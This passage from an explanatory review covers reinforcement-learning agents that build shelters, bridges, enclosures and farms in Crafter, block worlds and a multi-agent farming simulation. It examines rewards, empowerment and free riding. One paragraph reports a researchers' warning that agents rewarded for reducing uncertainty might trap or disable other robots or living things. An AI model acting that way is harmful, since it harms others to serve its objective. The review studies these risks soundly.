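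Lava ends the episode without loss of reward, whereas hunger and monsters take away health one or more points at a time. Because of discounting, regaining health later does not fully make up for losing it. If an agent loses one point now and regains it 20 steps later, the net reward is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

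The penalty of 10 that Park and colleagues used gave the agents in *CrafterDojo* a much stronger reason to build shelters than the game itself provides. In the example above, if deaths occur about halfway through the sleep, the penalty adds about 2.1 to the advantage of closing the cave, while the remaining achievements add only 0.22. The shelters these agents built show what agents can learn when survival matters a great deal. The evidence for shelters under the standard reward comes mainly from Hafner's qualitative account.

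### Planting is easier to learn than harvesting

Saplings are easier to measure than shelters because the game records both planting and eating. In Hafner's standard test of a million steps, DreamerV2 planted a sapling in 84.4% of episodes but ate a ripe plant in only 0.1%. Agents that acted at random planted one in 44.6%. Human experts planted in only 24% of their games but ate a plant in 8%. DreamerV2 had evidently learned to collect the point for planting.

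The run by Naderi and colleagues shows how much more training the harvest requires. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which their agent unlocked each achievement as training on the standard reward continued.

| Achievement | 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a table | 63.7 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
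| Place a stone | 0.5 | 70.9 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Place a sapling | 85.1 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Eat a ripe plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

The agent planted reliably by 10 million steps, but after 100 billion steps it still ate a plant in only about half of episodes. These figures come from a single training run, so the exact timing may vary. Matthews and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ten runs of a billion steps, where agents reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

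Delay explains much of the difficulty. Hafner says that a sapling may take many hundreds of steps to ripen. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 300 steps later is worth only 0.05 now. Meanwhile, the agent has to keep monsters away from the plant, when it could be collecting iron or making a sword. These other achievements make f large in the inequality for when building is worthwhile. Tending a plant becomes more attractive once the agent has unlocked most of them, if it stays alive long enough.

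Even a measured harvest is only partial evidence that an agent keeps a plantation. The agent can unlock the achievement with one plant that happened to survive, and it gets no further point for growing a second. A field of defended saplings, as in Hafner's account, would be worth the effort only if it kept the agent fed.

### Higher scores and the amount of building

Scores have risen a great deal since 2021, when DreamerV2 had the best result in Hafner's test, scoring 10.0% with a return of about 41% of the maximum. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a score of 35.6% and a return of 72.5%, using the same budget of a million steps but in Craftax-Classic. Their agent, which also learns a model of the world, has a higher return than Hafner's human experts (72.5% against 65.0%) but a lower score (35.6% against 50.5%), because it unlocks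 more achievements in a typical episode but does worse on the rare ones.

With far more training, 10 billion steps, the agents of Park and colleagues nearly solved Craftax-Classic, reaching an average score of 97.3%. The full version of Craftax, which has 65 achievements spread over nine floors, remains much harder. The agent from Kim and colleagues obtained about 7% of the maximum return there after a million steps.

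These gains do not show whether agents build more. An agent gets the same credit for placing one stone as for building a fortress, and the success rate for placing stone is already 100% by 10 billion steps. The harvest figures do show that longer training can lead agents to cultivate more when the game rewards it.

In full Craftax, higher reward went with less cultivation. Matthews and colleagues compared several algorithms over a billion steps, and PPO with memory earned the most reward but ignored the achievement for eating a plant. An algorithm with a bonus for novelty within each episode ate plants most often, but its total reward was significantly lower than that of plain PPO. Matthews and colleagues explain that stronger agents leave easy achievements on the surface, such as defeating zombies, for more valuable ones underground. This may also be why they eat fewer plants.

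The reward also affects how long agents live, and so how much use they have for a shelter. Park and colleagues trained one imitation model on episodes from an expert trained with the standard reward, and another on episodes from an expert trained with the penalty for dying. The first model survived for an average of 324 steps and scored 77.7%, while the second survived for 7,191 and scored 97.8%. The second model lives through many more nights, so it probably has more occasion to build, but survival time doesn't measure how many shelters it builds. Applying the existing shelter labels to both experts would show how much of the building depends on the penalty.

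## Building without an outside reward

In Crafter and hide-and-seek, agents altered their worlds to raise a score that designers had tied to events in the game. An agent can also build without such a score if it is designed to seek some general property of its situation. Researchers have tried two nearly opposite properties: empowerment, which is high when the agent has many options, and familiarity, which is high when little around the agent changes.

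### How to calculate empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define empowerment as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it:

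I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, of someone who does not know which action the agent chose. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. The result depends on how often the agent chooses each action, and empowerment is the highest value that any such distribution p(a) can produce:

E = max I(A; S), over all distributions p(a)

In a deterministic world, the action settles the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment over n steps then becomes

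Eₙ = log₂(number of states the agent can reach in n steps).

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. It can step left, step right or stay still, so it can be in three places one step later, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it digs one side passage, it can be in four places, and its empowerment rises to 2 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to dig, even if the passage is empty.

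Counting the places an agent can reach can overstate its empowerment when its actions have random results. If the floor of the original corridor is so slippery that a step is equally likely to carry the agent left or right, the agent can still end up in three places. But it can control only whether it moves or stays, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

The measure covers what the agent could do, even if it never does it. It also depends on which parts of the later state the designers include. Painting the corridor red adds nothing if only the agent's location counts, but if wall colour counts too, a pot of paint may raise the measure more than a side passage would.

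### The same program in three bodies

Salge and colleagues tested the idea in small block worlds inspired by Minecraft. The agent can carry one block. Its twelve actions are four moves, taking or placing a block in any of six directions, destroying the block it carries, and doing nothing. The standard agent climbs onto a block when the space above it is free and falls when there is nothing beneath it, but blocks stay in mid-air.

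Twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion different sequences of 15 steps, too many to check. The program therefore estimates empowerment from a sample. At every turn it simulates each of the twelve actions, then 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps from each resulting state. For each action, it counts the different locations where the agent ends up, and it takes the action with the highest count. This requires 180,000 simulated steps for each real one.

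These agents compute empowerment and do not train a policy. They have an exact simulator of their world from the start, and they do not get better at building with practice. Their building therefore does not count as emergent behaviour, although the program contains no reference to stairs or bridges.

Sampling underestimates empowerment unevenly. A location that one random sequence in 1,000 reaches has a 63% chance of being counted, while one that only one sequence in 10,000 reaches has a chance below 10%. The count therefore favours locations the agent can reach in several ways. The randomness also varies the agent's behaviour when several actions are about equally good, which Salge and colleagues found can help it leave a local optimum.

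The first experiment used the same program in three bodies. Each agent started on the surface of a world three squares wide, three long and eight high, with earth in the lowest five levels. The table shows typical results after 1,000 turns.

| Body | What the agent left behind | Which bodies the result suited |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs one block at a time | A pit, and stairs made from the blocks it dug out | The climber |
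| Cannot climb | An almost unchanged surface | The other two bodies more than its own |
| Flies and does not fall | An open shaft in the middle, often with blocks still standing at the corners | The flyer |

The climbing agent usually dug down first and then used the blocks to reach the upper levels. The pit often served as a staircase too. Earth was only an obstacle to the flying agent, so it took blocks and destroyed them. The agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. Its estimated empowerment still included the places it could have reached by digging down. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure that counts only states from which the agent can return.

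To find out which body each altered world suited, they calculated on each turn how much empowerment the other bodies would have in the builder's place. In the climber's world, the climber's own empowerment rose until about turn 700 and ended higher than that of the other two bodies. The flyer's world was likewise best for the flyer. The climber's world was sometimes good for a flyer too, for instance between turns 500 and 600, but only by accident.

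This test separates building from moving to a better place. A staircase remains useful after its builder has gone, whereas an agent that walks to the centre of a maze improves only its own position. The separation is incomplete because each substitute stood exactly where the builder was standing. The published curves also come from only one typical run per body, but they show that what counts as an improvement depends on the body.

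*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013), an earlier abstract, used the same kind of world with 10,000 sampled sequences. The agent dug tunnels when earth filled the world and built stairs when earth filled only the lower half. An agent that chose its actions at random left the earth nearly untouched, so having these actions available was not enough to produce the stairs.

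Salge and Polani suggested that many such agents might jointly improve a world for their common benefit, like insects building a hive. They did not test this with several agents, and the later comparison of agents with different bodies makes shared benefit less likely in a mixed group, because a flying agent would remove a climbing agent's stairs.

### Bridges, islands and tunnels

The next two experiments added lava, which kills an agent on any neighbouring square. Because a dead agent cannot move, all its sampled sequences end in the same place and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero, so the program needs no separate penalty for dying.

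In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. Within 50 turns, the agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. The program selects only the best next state, so it never plans the bridge as a whole. Picking up a block already raises the count, because some sampled sequences then place the block and end on the other side.

Empowerment can reward the agent for an unfinished bridge, whereas a reward for reaching the far bank would give it nothing until it arrived. The method uses a simulator to try out the crossing in advance, many times per turn. It depends on that simulator and on the bridge being short enough to fit into 15 steps.

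In the other world, lava spread over the surface from one corner. The starting position was always the same, but random sampling led the agents to different solutions:

- *An island*, the most common result: the agent placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes linking it to other blocks.
- *A cave*: the agent dug down, closed the hole above itself and excavated tunnels without breaking through the ceiling.
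- *A dam and trench*: the agent placed and removed blocks until the lava could spread no further.

None of the agents died in about 50 trials. Going underground sharply reduced an agent's options at first, but once it had dug tunnels it had more options than an agent on an island. Many agents still ended up on islands because they always chose the best next state and could not plan for a temporary loss.

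Salge and colleagues concede that a reinforcement-learning agent with a large penalty for touching lava would avoid it too, but they argue that a single measure produced stairs, bridges and caves, which a designer would otherwise have to reward separately. They add that evolution might favour such a drive for the same reason, since it would still work in situations for which an animal has no instinct. The experiments support the claim about versatility only for movement, because the measure counted only location. Every structure the agents built helped them move around or kept them able to.

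### Learning empowerment in Crafter

Ji and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither the exact simulator nor the short list of locations. Their agents learn from experience in worlds too large for either, including Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter. The method uses two policies.

One policy carries out skills. It receives a random code of 16 numbers before it starts and learns to behave differently for different codes. A separate network, the classifier, estimates the code from the state in which the skill began and a later state. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier recognises the code, so it learns skills with distinguishable results.

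The other policy learns to reach states that are good starting points for skills. Its reward at each state is an estimate of how many distinguishable skills the agent could carry out from there. In Craftax-Classic, this policy acts for the first 100 steps of a run, and the skill policy then follows a single code for up to 900 steps.

Skill learning gives a lower bound on empowerment. If z is the code, s₀ the state where the skill starts and s₊ a later state, then

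average of log₂[q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)] ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ E(s₀)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing the code and q is the probability that the classifier assigns to it afterwards. Suppose there are eight equally likely skills. If the classifier always identifies the right one, the average is log₂(1 ÷ 1/8), or 3 bits. If it can only narrow the choice to two, the average is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8), or 2 bits. If the outcome doesn't help it tell the skills apart, the average is zero.

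The estimate can be too low because the classifier may miss differences that exist, or because the agent may not have learned the best set of skills. The bound also holds only on average and for an exact calculation. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not meet the assumptions behind their proof that training improves the bound.

The designers still had to choose which features of the scene counted toward empowerment. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When all 42 features counted, the robot could gain empowerment without touching the ball, and it walked to the middle of the arena, from which its skills spread out in every direction. When only the ball's position counted, the robot could gain empowerment only by controlling the ball, so it went to the ball and its skills kicked it in different directions.

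In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues counted only the 12 inventory features toward empowerment. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment from being able to lower its own health.

The agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run after a billion steps, although achievements earned them no reward. Ji and colleagues compare this with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without an outside reward. That figure comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), a study with some of the same authors. In that study, agents given an exploration bonus unlocked more achievements than agents given any of three other intrinsic rewards or agents following a random policy.

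Two features of the set-up favour the new method in this comparison. Its classifier learned from 0.9 extra simulated steps for every step in the official count, so a billion steps is actually about 1.9 billion. Also, 16 of the 22 achievements are for collecting an item, making a tool or placing something, all of which change the inventory, so counting only the inventory steers the agent towards many of the achievements.

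Agents still learn far more with an outside reward. Those that Matthews and colleagues trained on the game's own reward reliably unlocked all but two achievements in the same number of steps.

Ji and colleagues ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time. When they trained the two policies in separate runs instead of switching from one to the other, the preparing policy unlocked few achievements in Craftax-Classic, which supports the two-stage design. When they changed how the classifier used the starting state, the empowerment estimate collapsed but the number of achievements stayed high, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from empowerment.

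A change to the skill reward had a similar effect. For the first 30% of training, the standard method uses the classifier's raw score as the reward, which encourages exploration but does not give a valid lower bound. It then phases in a correction that makes the bound valid. Agents that kept the raw score throughout unlocked more than nine achievements, better than the standard method, while agents that had the correction from the start unlocked far fewer. Much of the progress in the game seems to come from the exploratory reward, which is related to empowerment but does not measure it.

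### Houses of plants and crafting tables

Ji and colleagues report that early in training the agent built a "house" from plants and crafting tables, and they describe such building as a defence against enemies at night. If this is right, the agent discovered shelter with no outside reward for surviving or placing anything.

The main figure shows one training run for each example. The appendix adds pictures from the other four runs, with the placed tiles outlined, so all five agents altered their surroundings in some way. But the researchers selected these pictures and don't report how often the agents built, how often the tiles formed a closed ring, or whether agents inside a ring lived longer.

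A simpler explanation is also possible: the enclosure could be a by-product of spending materials. This is an inference from the set-up, not a finding of Ji and colleagues. Planting uses up a sapling and making a table uses up wood, so both actions change the inventory, which is the classifier's only input. An agent whose code leads it to plant everything it has will therefore be easy to tell from one whose code leads it to hoard saplings. An agent that keeps placing saplings and tables on the squares around it will end up partly or wholly enclosed.

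Several details fit this explanation. Ji and colleagues report that the agent builds houses, among other things, while carrying out a skill, when its reward depends on recognisable changes to the inventory. The number of saplings is also easy to control. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), an agent trained for a billion steps in the same game collected nine saplings in 98% of attempts but almost never made an iron tool. The raw classifier score, which applies early in training, further favours skills that change the inventory a lot.

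Protection is still a possible reason to build, because a dead agent can no longer change its inventory, so a skill that keeps the agent alive can earn more reward. But Ji and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of only 20 steps. A wall that stops a zombie now is therefore worth building, but safety through the rest of a long night adds little to the agent's expected return. The agents probably didn't plant for food either, since a sapling may take hundreds of steps to ripen.

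For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for staying alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. They do not mention it building houses, which is a little surprising if houses are mainly useful for survival, but it may never have gathered the materials.

The evidence supports the claim that these agents learn to place lasting objects without an outside reward. It does not yet show that they build shelters for protection. A version of the game in which placing plants and tables left the inventory unchanged would help test whether they do. If the agents still enclosed themselves when zombies came near, protection would be the better explanation.

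### Altering the world to keep it familiar

An agent can also have a reason to build if it earns reward for avoiding surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

r = log p(s)

where s is the current state and p is a model of the states that the agent has seen so far in the episode. The more familiar the state, the higher the reward. An empowered agent in a corridor would dig a side passage to gain another place to go. A surprise-minimising agent has no such reason, and if monsters sometimes came out of the passage it would do better to block it.

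An agent rewarded for familiarity can gain by building a lasting structure. Suppose the weather has eight equally likely forms, so each step outdoors earns log₂(1/8), or −3, while each step inside an unchanging shelter earns close to 0. If building takes ten steps in unfamiliar states that earn −10 each, the agent loses 70 compared with standing in the weather. It recovers this after about 24 steps indoors, plus the time the shelter takes to become familiar.

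Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter against the weather. In their actual experiments, the clearest example of an agent altering its world is Tetris, where new pieces keep arriving and the board becomes more disordered unless the player clears rows. Their agent learned to clear rows and stay alive just as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse over time because they piled the pieces into more and more different patterns.

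The researchers could also choose what the agent built by filling the model with pictures of a particular arrangement of blocks before the game began. The agent then built towards this familiar state, placing pieces to imitate a box or a checkerboard.

In the other tasks, the agents mostly changed their own position. They learned to dodge fireballs, to keep their balance on a pedestal and, with an added bonus for exploration, to find the doors to a room that enemies could not enter. Moving to a calmer place is often easier than making the current one calmer, and a reward for familiar observations favors neither.

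In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to stop agents from earning reward simply by hiding. Their agent learns a model of its world that tracks objects it cannot currently see, and its uncertainty about them grows while they are out of view. The reward is higher when the agent's present belief about the world resembles its beliefs so far in the episode. Hiding no longer helps much, because the agent still has to account for whatever is moving elsewhere.

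The simplest test has two rooms, one empty and one with particles that drift about until the agent freezes them. The agents behaved differently depending on their reward:

- *Stable beliefs*: the agent looked for the particles and froze them.
- *Familiar observations*, as in SMiRL: the agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
- *Information gained*: the agent found the particles and watched them.
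- *Empowerment*, estimated from images: the agent looked at the particles somewhat more than a random agent would, but did not learn to control them.

The last result is weak evidence about empowerment as a motive, because the problem may lie in the estimation method. Ji and colleagues also tested that method, and it did poorly in their larger tasks too.

Freezing the particles counts as environment modification because they stay still for the rest of the episode. In a three-dimensional room with a bouncing box, the agent with stable beliefs also tended to approach the box and freeze it. Agents with a variant of the reward often pinned the box against a wall with their bodies. This works only while the agent stands there, just as the hiders' box shielded them only while they carried it in front of them. In a shooting game, the agent turned on the spot and shot approaching monsters.

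Rhinehart and colleagues tested each reward in three training runs per task, and the agents rewarded for stable beliefs controlled their surroundings more than those trained with the earlier methods. The alterations are simple. The designers supplied freezing as a single action, so the agent had to discover only what to freeze and when. The paper opens with a cartoon of an agent fencing in a goat and building a house for shelter from the weather, but none of the experiments involved that kind of building.

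The fence illustrates a risk that Rhinehart and colleagues raise. Other agents and living things are major sources of uncertainty, and an agent with this reward can reduce its uncertainty by trapping them. The researchers warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that a robot without safeguards might trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce future uncertainty more. They did not test either case, but the agents that froze particles and shot monsters were following the same incentive.

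## Farming by agents that water, weed and sow

In the farming world of Hamon and colleagues, agents have to keep tending the ground because neglected fields go back to weeds, whereas placing a table or freezing a particle alters a simulated world only once. The agents earn an external reward, as those in Crafter did, but several of them share one map and each can eat what another has grown. The experiment therefore tests whether separate learners can discover work that takes several seasons to produce a reward, and what happens to that work when some of them leave it to the others.

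### Plants, water and seasons

The map has 900 squares, and the pool in the middle covers 25 of them. Three kinds of plant compete for the ground.

| Plant | Reward for harvesting it | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.5 when fully grown on dry ground, plus 0.5 for each step the ground has been wet that season | From seeds, in summer |
| Weed | None | From seeds, in summer, with an advantage over the crop |
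| Wild food | 1 | At random on any square, replacing a crop plant or weed that stands there |

Harvesting any plant also reduces the agent's reward by a small fixed amount. Pulling a weed therefore lowers the reward immediately, and any benefit comes later.

The value of the crop follows from this formula:

R = (1 + W) / (1 + exp[−ξ(g − 1)])

Here g is the plant's growth, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of steps its square has been wet in the current season. The constant ξ sets how steeply the value rises as the plant grows. For a fully grown plant, the exponential equals 1 for any ξ, so R is (1 + W)/2.

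The crop's reward depends on water in the formula published by Hamon and colleagues, although they describe it as the most rewarding plant. On dry ground, a fully grown crop plant is worth half as much as wild food. One wet step makes the two equal, and nine wet steps make the crop worth 5. An agent that has not yet learned to water has little reason to prefer the crop.

Water also affects seeding. During the last ten steps of summer, each plant may scatter seeds onto its own square and the eight around it. A crop plant on watered ground counts double in the seeding calculation, so watering crops one summer also increases the number that grow the next. The water gradually evaporates, so agents have to bring more.

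Summer and winter last 20 steps each. Seeds sprout at the beginning of summer, and at the beginning of winter the plants die and leave only seeds, some of which disappear before they can sprout. An episode of 1,024 steps contains about 25 of these cycles. The paper's methods section gives this number, but another passage gives 40, probably a slip for the 40 steps in each cycle.

### How the crop competes with the weed

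When summer begins, each square gets a crop plant, a weed or nothing. The chances depend on how many seeds of each kind lie there. If s₁ is the number of crop seeds and s₂ the number of weed seeds, the two plants first receive these weights:

crop weight = α₁s₁ / (1 + β₂₁s₂)

weed weight = α₂s₂ / (1 + β₁₂s₁)

The α values set how readily each kind of seed sprouts, and the β values set how strongly it suppresses the other. Each kind has a weight of at most 1. The weight for bare ground is 1 minus the sum of those two weights, or zero if the sum exceeds 1. The simulation then raises all three weights to a power and divides each result by their total to get probabilities.

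Suppose a square has two seeds of each kind, and take these values, invented for illustration: both α values are 0.3, the weed suppresses the crop with β₂₁ = 1, the crop suppresses the weed less, with β₁₂ = 0.25, and the power is 2. The crop's weight is 0.6/3, or 0.2, and the weed's is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for bare ground. Squaring the three weights gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16, which total 0.36, so the crop's chance is 0.04/0.36, or 11%.

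The next table shows how an agent could improve those odds.

| Seeds on the square | Chance of a crop plant | Chance of a weed | Chance of bare ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crop, 2 weed | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 4 crop, 2 weed | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 crop, no weed | 69% | 0% | 31% |

Sowing two more seeds helps a good deal in this example, but keeping weed seeds off the square helps more. An agent can keep them off by pulling weeds before the last ten steps of summer, when weeds scatter their seeds. It takes the penalty for harvesting immediately and sees the result no earlier than the following summer.

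### Four separate learners

The main runs have four agents. Each has its own network and learns only from its own experience and reward, unlike the hiders and seekers, who shared a network and were rewarded as teams. A farming agent that waters a square gets no reward if another agent eats the plant.

The network is a Transformer, the architecture that large language models also use. It takes in the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards, so the agent can use information about a field that has gone out of view. Training lasts a million episodes, or about a billion steps. Each agent's world keeps changing during training because the other three agents are learning too.

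### From foraging to farming

Hamon and colleagues divide one successful run, with scarce wild food and a discount factor of 0.999, into three phases. At first, the agents live by foraging. Over a long transition, they water more, travel less and eat less wild food, and the number of crop plants rises steeply. After about 500,000 episodes, they have nearly given up foraging and stay close to their crops.

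Hamon's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an earlier version of the experiment and shows more of the intermediate stages. In one run, agents began dropping water very early, and watering and crop growth then rose together. The agents also crowded together for a time and more often used the action that protects nearby crops from others. Later they spread out somewhat and protected crops less. Hamon suggests that they may have learned to work the ground collectively and to cover a larger area, but says this possibility needs more measurement.

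Hamon and colleagues counted the weeds on the squares next to each crop plant to find out whether the agents were weeding specifically around their crops. The average fell during training as the agents removed more weeds. The count is a good test because agents that pulled weeds at random would have thinned them across the whole map without clearing the ground around the crops in particular.

The agents grew their crops beside the pool. Hamon suggests this is likely because water is close at hand there and weeds cannot invade from the pool's side.

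Untrained agents acted much the same all year, while trained ones removed weeds in summer and carried water and sowed seeds in winter. This pattern follows partly from the rules, since weeds die when winter begins and agents cannot pull them until the next summer. The rules do not force agents to sow and water in winter, but there are good reasons to. An agent gives up less by working then, because there is no crop to eat. Its seeds also have to be on the ground before summer starts, and if the soil is already wet when they sprout, the plants gain value from the first step.

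The map resets every episode, so the trained agents start among scattered seeds each time and build up a field within about 25 cycles.

In one run from the thesis, the agents also divided the work. One agent brought all the water, while another did most of the sowing and protecting but less of the weeding. Hamon notes that most groups that learned to farm did not specialise so clearly, and that their members did nearly every job.

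Farming is emergent for the same reason that watering is. The agents also had more to discover, because they had to learn the right order and place for several separate jobs.

### Short foresight and plentiful wild food

Hamon and colleagues repeated the training with every combination of four discount factors and four growth rates of wild food. They compared the number of crop plants, the wild food eaten, the watering and the weeding. All four measures indicated farming under the same conditions, when wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high.

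The thesis compared discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, and farming emerged fully only at 0.999. This is a little surprising, because an agent that waters in winter can eat the result the next summer, perhaps 30 steps later, and a reward that far away keeps 74% of its value at γ = 0.99.

One likely explanation is that a field's benefits are spread over many cycles. Each summer's plants provide the next summer's seeds, so a plant that an agent eats too early will leave none. The table below converts the three discount factors into seasonal cycles. Its last column shows how fast the crop must multiply for an agent to do as well by leaving a plant alone for one cycle as by eating it now, if the agent can count on eating the offspring.

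| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (cycles) | Value of a reward of 1 after one cycle | Value after five cycles | Growth per cycle needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 49% |
| 0.995 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 4% |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the horizon spans about the whole episode, so almost any growth makes it worthwhile to leave some plants standing. At 0.99, an agent does better to eat early unless the crop multiplies quickly. In the thesis, agents that farmed ate later in the episode, on average, than agents that foraged, which fits this account.

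Plentiful wild food prevents farming for a different reason. The thesis also attributes this to foraging being a local optimum. Groups that farmed where wild food was scarce earned much more than groups that foraged where it was abundant, which Hamon adds as evidence that the foragers missed a better policy.

Another experiment in the thesis, in which Hamon kept the discount factor at 0.999 and varied the bonus for unpredictable behaviour, supports this interpretation. Agents took up farming where the bonus was large and wild food scarce, and kept foraging where the bonus was small and wild food plentiful. If farming had simply been a poor choice in the other worlds, a larger bonus should not have helped. The average reward per episode ranged from roughly 100 to 350 across the settings.

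These maps are a better guide to where farming is likely than to its exact boundaries. The value for each setting is an average of only three training runs, so a middling value could mean that agents farmed a little in all three runs, or a lot in one and not at all in the other two. Hamon calls the results preliminary and says that the computation required grows quickly as more values are tested.

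These simulations also don't settle how people began to farm. Hamon and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that domestication rarely began where resources were plentiful, while Masterson, in *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger*, reports on population modelling that suggests the opposite.

### When wild food returns

Hamon and colleagues tested whether agents that took up farming because wild food was scarce would go back to foraging once it was plentiful again. During training, they gradually changed the growth rate of wild food from high to low and back to high. The agents foraged at first and switched to farming as wild food declined. They kept farming after wild food recovered past the level at which they had switched, and the crop continued to increase.

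With the same amount of wild food, agents forage or farm depending on their history. This is an example of hysteresis, in which an effect remains after its cause has been reversed. Hamon and colleagues call the farming state a lock-in and consider it effectively irreversible.

They attribute it to feedback between population size, changes to the environment and the abundance of resources. Two of these can have played only a limited part in this run, because the number of agents was fixed and only the trained networks carried over from one episode to the next. An agent that already knows how to farm can earn the full return from farming as soon as an episode begins, whereas one that only knows how to forage would first have to learn to farm through a long period of clumsy and unrewarding attempts.

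On this view, the agents are stuck foraging until scarcity leads them to learn to farm. They may keep farming afterwards simply because it brings more reward than foraging at every level of wild food in the experiment. One could test this by placing trained foragers and trained farmers in the same rich world and comparing their rewards. If the farmers got more, "lock-in" would be a misleading name for their continued farming, because it would also be their best option.

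### A simplified model with two strategies

To look for the origin of the hysteresis, Hamon and colleagues wrote a much simpler model without learning. It has no map and no individual agents. A is the fraction of the population that farms, and everyone else forages. The fraction changes according to the replicator equation, in which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads:

dA/dt = A(1 − A)(π_A − π_F)

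Here π_A is the payoff of farming and π_F the payoff of foraging. P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the shares of the land under crops, weeds and wild plants. The parameter μ sets how quickly wild plants grow back. The researchers lowered μ slowly from 1.2 to 0.8 and then raised it again.

The model reproduces the main pattern. Nearly everyone forages until μ falls below a threshold, and then nearly everyone switches to farming. The population keeps farming when μ rises back above that threshold, and would return to foraging only above a second, higher one. In this model, a mixed population always moves towards all farming or all foraging.

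In the model, the crop increases sharply after the switch and then slowly declines as wild plants recover, whereas the learning agents kept expanding theirs. Hamon and colleagues attribute the difference to learning, which the model leaves out. The model's second threshold also qualifies the word "irreversible", because the learning agents may have a similar threshold beyond the range of wild food in the experiment.

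A closer look at the payoffs suggests that the resemblance is weaker still. With the published equations and values, the advantage of farming is

π_A − π_F = s(P₃) − 0.6P₁ − 0.54P₂ − 0.7

The first term, s(P₃), is the foragers' penalty for searching, which rises as wild plants become scarce. The other terms are the crop's baseline disadvantage, the penalty for weeding and the penalty for tending. Food from wild plants cancels out because both strategies receive it.

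Only the search cost favours farming. A larger crop makes the difference smaller, so the harvest cannot explain why this population keeps farming. The feedback must come from wild plants. In the model, farmers come across these plants more often than foragers do (a rate of 1.4 compared with 1), and so keep them scarcer. At μ = 1, wild plants settle at 50% of the land if everyone forages and 42% if everyone farms. This scarcity keeps the search cost high for anyone who might return to foraging.

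The learning agents, by contrast, hardly ate any wild food once they were farming. The simplified model shows that lock-in can arise without learning, but it is poor evidence about why lock-in occurred in the main experiment, where the cause was probably not farmers making wild plants scarce.

### Why farming failed in larger groups

Hamon and colleagues varied the number of agents and found that farming emerged only in groups of up to about five, and only where wild food grew slowly enough. Larger groups continued to forage.

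The researchers blame free riders, which they call cheaters and which also cause trouble in games about cleaning a river or replanting berries. Suppose that some tending costs an agent 1 unit of wild food and adds 5.5 units to a crop that everyone shares equally. These numbers are invented, but they show how group size matters:

| Agents | Share of the crop that goes back to the agent that did the work | Is the work worthwhile for that agent? |
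|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.10 | Yes, by a narrow margin |
| 6 | 0.92 | No |
| 10 | 0.55 | No |

The whole group gains 4.5 units in every row, but y in the inequality for when building is worthwhile shrinks as the group grows.

Sharing is less equal than this in the simulated world, because an agent can stay beside its plants and protect the squares around it. This may explain why groups of four did so well. Hamon found no strong free riding in the groups of four that farmed, and every agent in them did some watering, sowing or weeding. Hamon proposes removing the protect action to see whether it explains the result. The same test would be useful for the larger groups.

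The limit rose to about ten when agents began each episode where they had finished the previous one, instead of at random positions. A plausible reason is that agents who had been working by the pool then started beside it, ahead of rivals who had been foraging elsewhere, and so kept more of what they grew, a little as if they owned the ground around the pool.

However, the evidence that free riders are the cause is mostly indirect. Hamon and colleagues describe cheaters invading, which suggests that farming starts in large groups and then breaks down, but they also say that large groups remain in a foraging regime, which suggests that it never starts. For watering and weeding, their maps show the most active agent in each group. Where even that agent hardly waters, the finished group has no farmers for others to exploit.

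Free riding early in training could produce this result if the first attempts at watering fed other agents, so that the learning algorithm never reinforced watering. Larger groups could also fail even without free riding, because with 20 agents learning at once, each agent's environment changes more between batches of experience and the algorithm has more difficulty connecting watering to eating. A record of each agent's work and harvest during training would help distinguish these explanations. Free riders would eat crops that others had tended, whereas a group that had failed to learn would have few tended crops.

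### Copying successful policies

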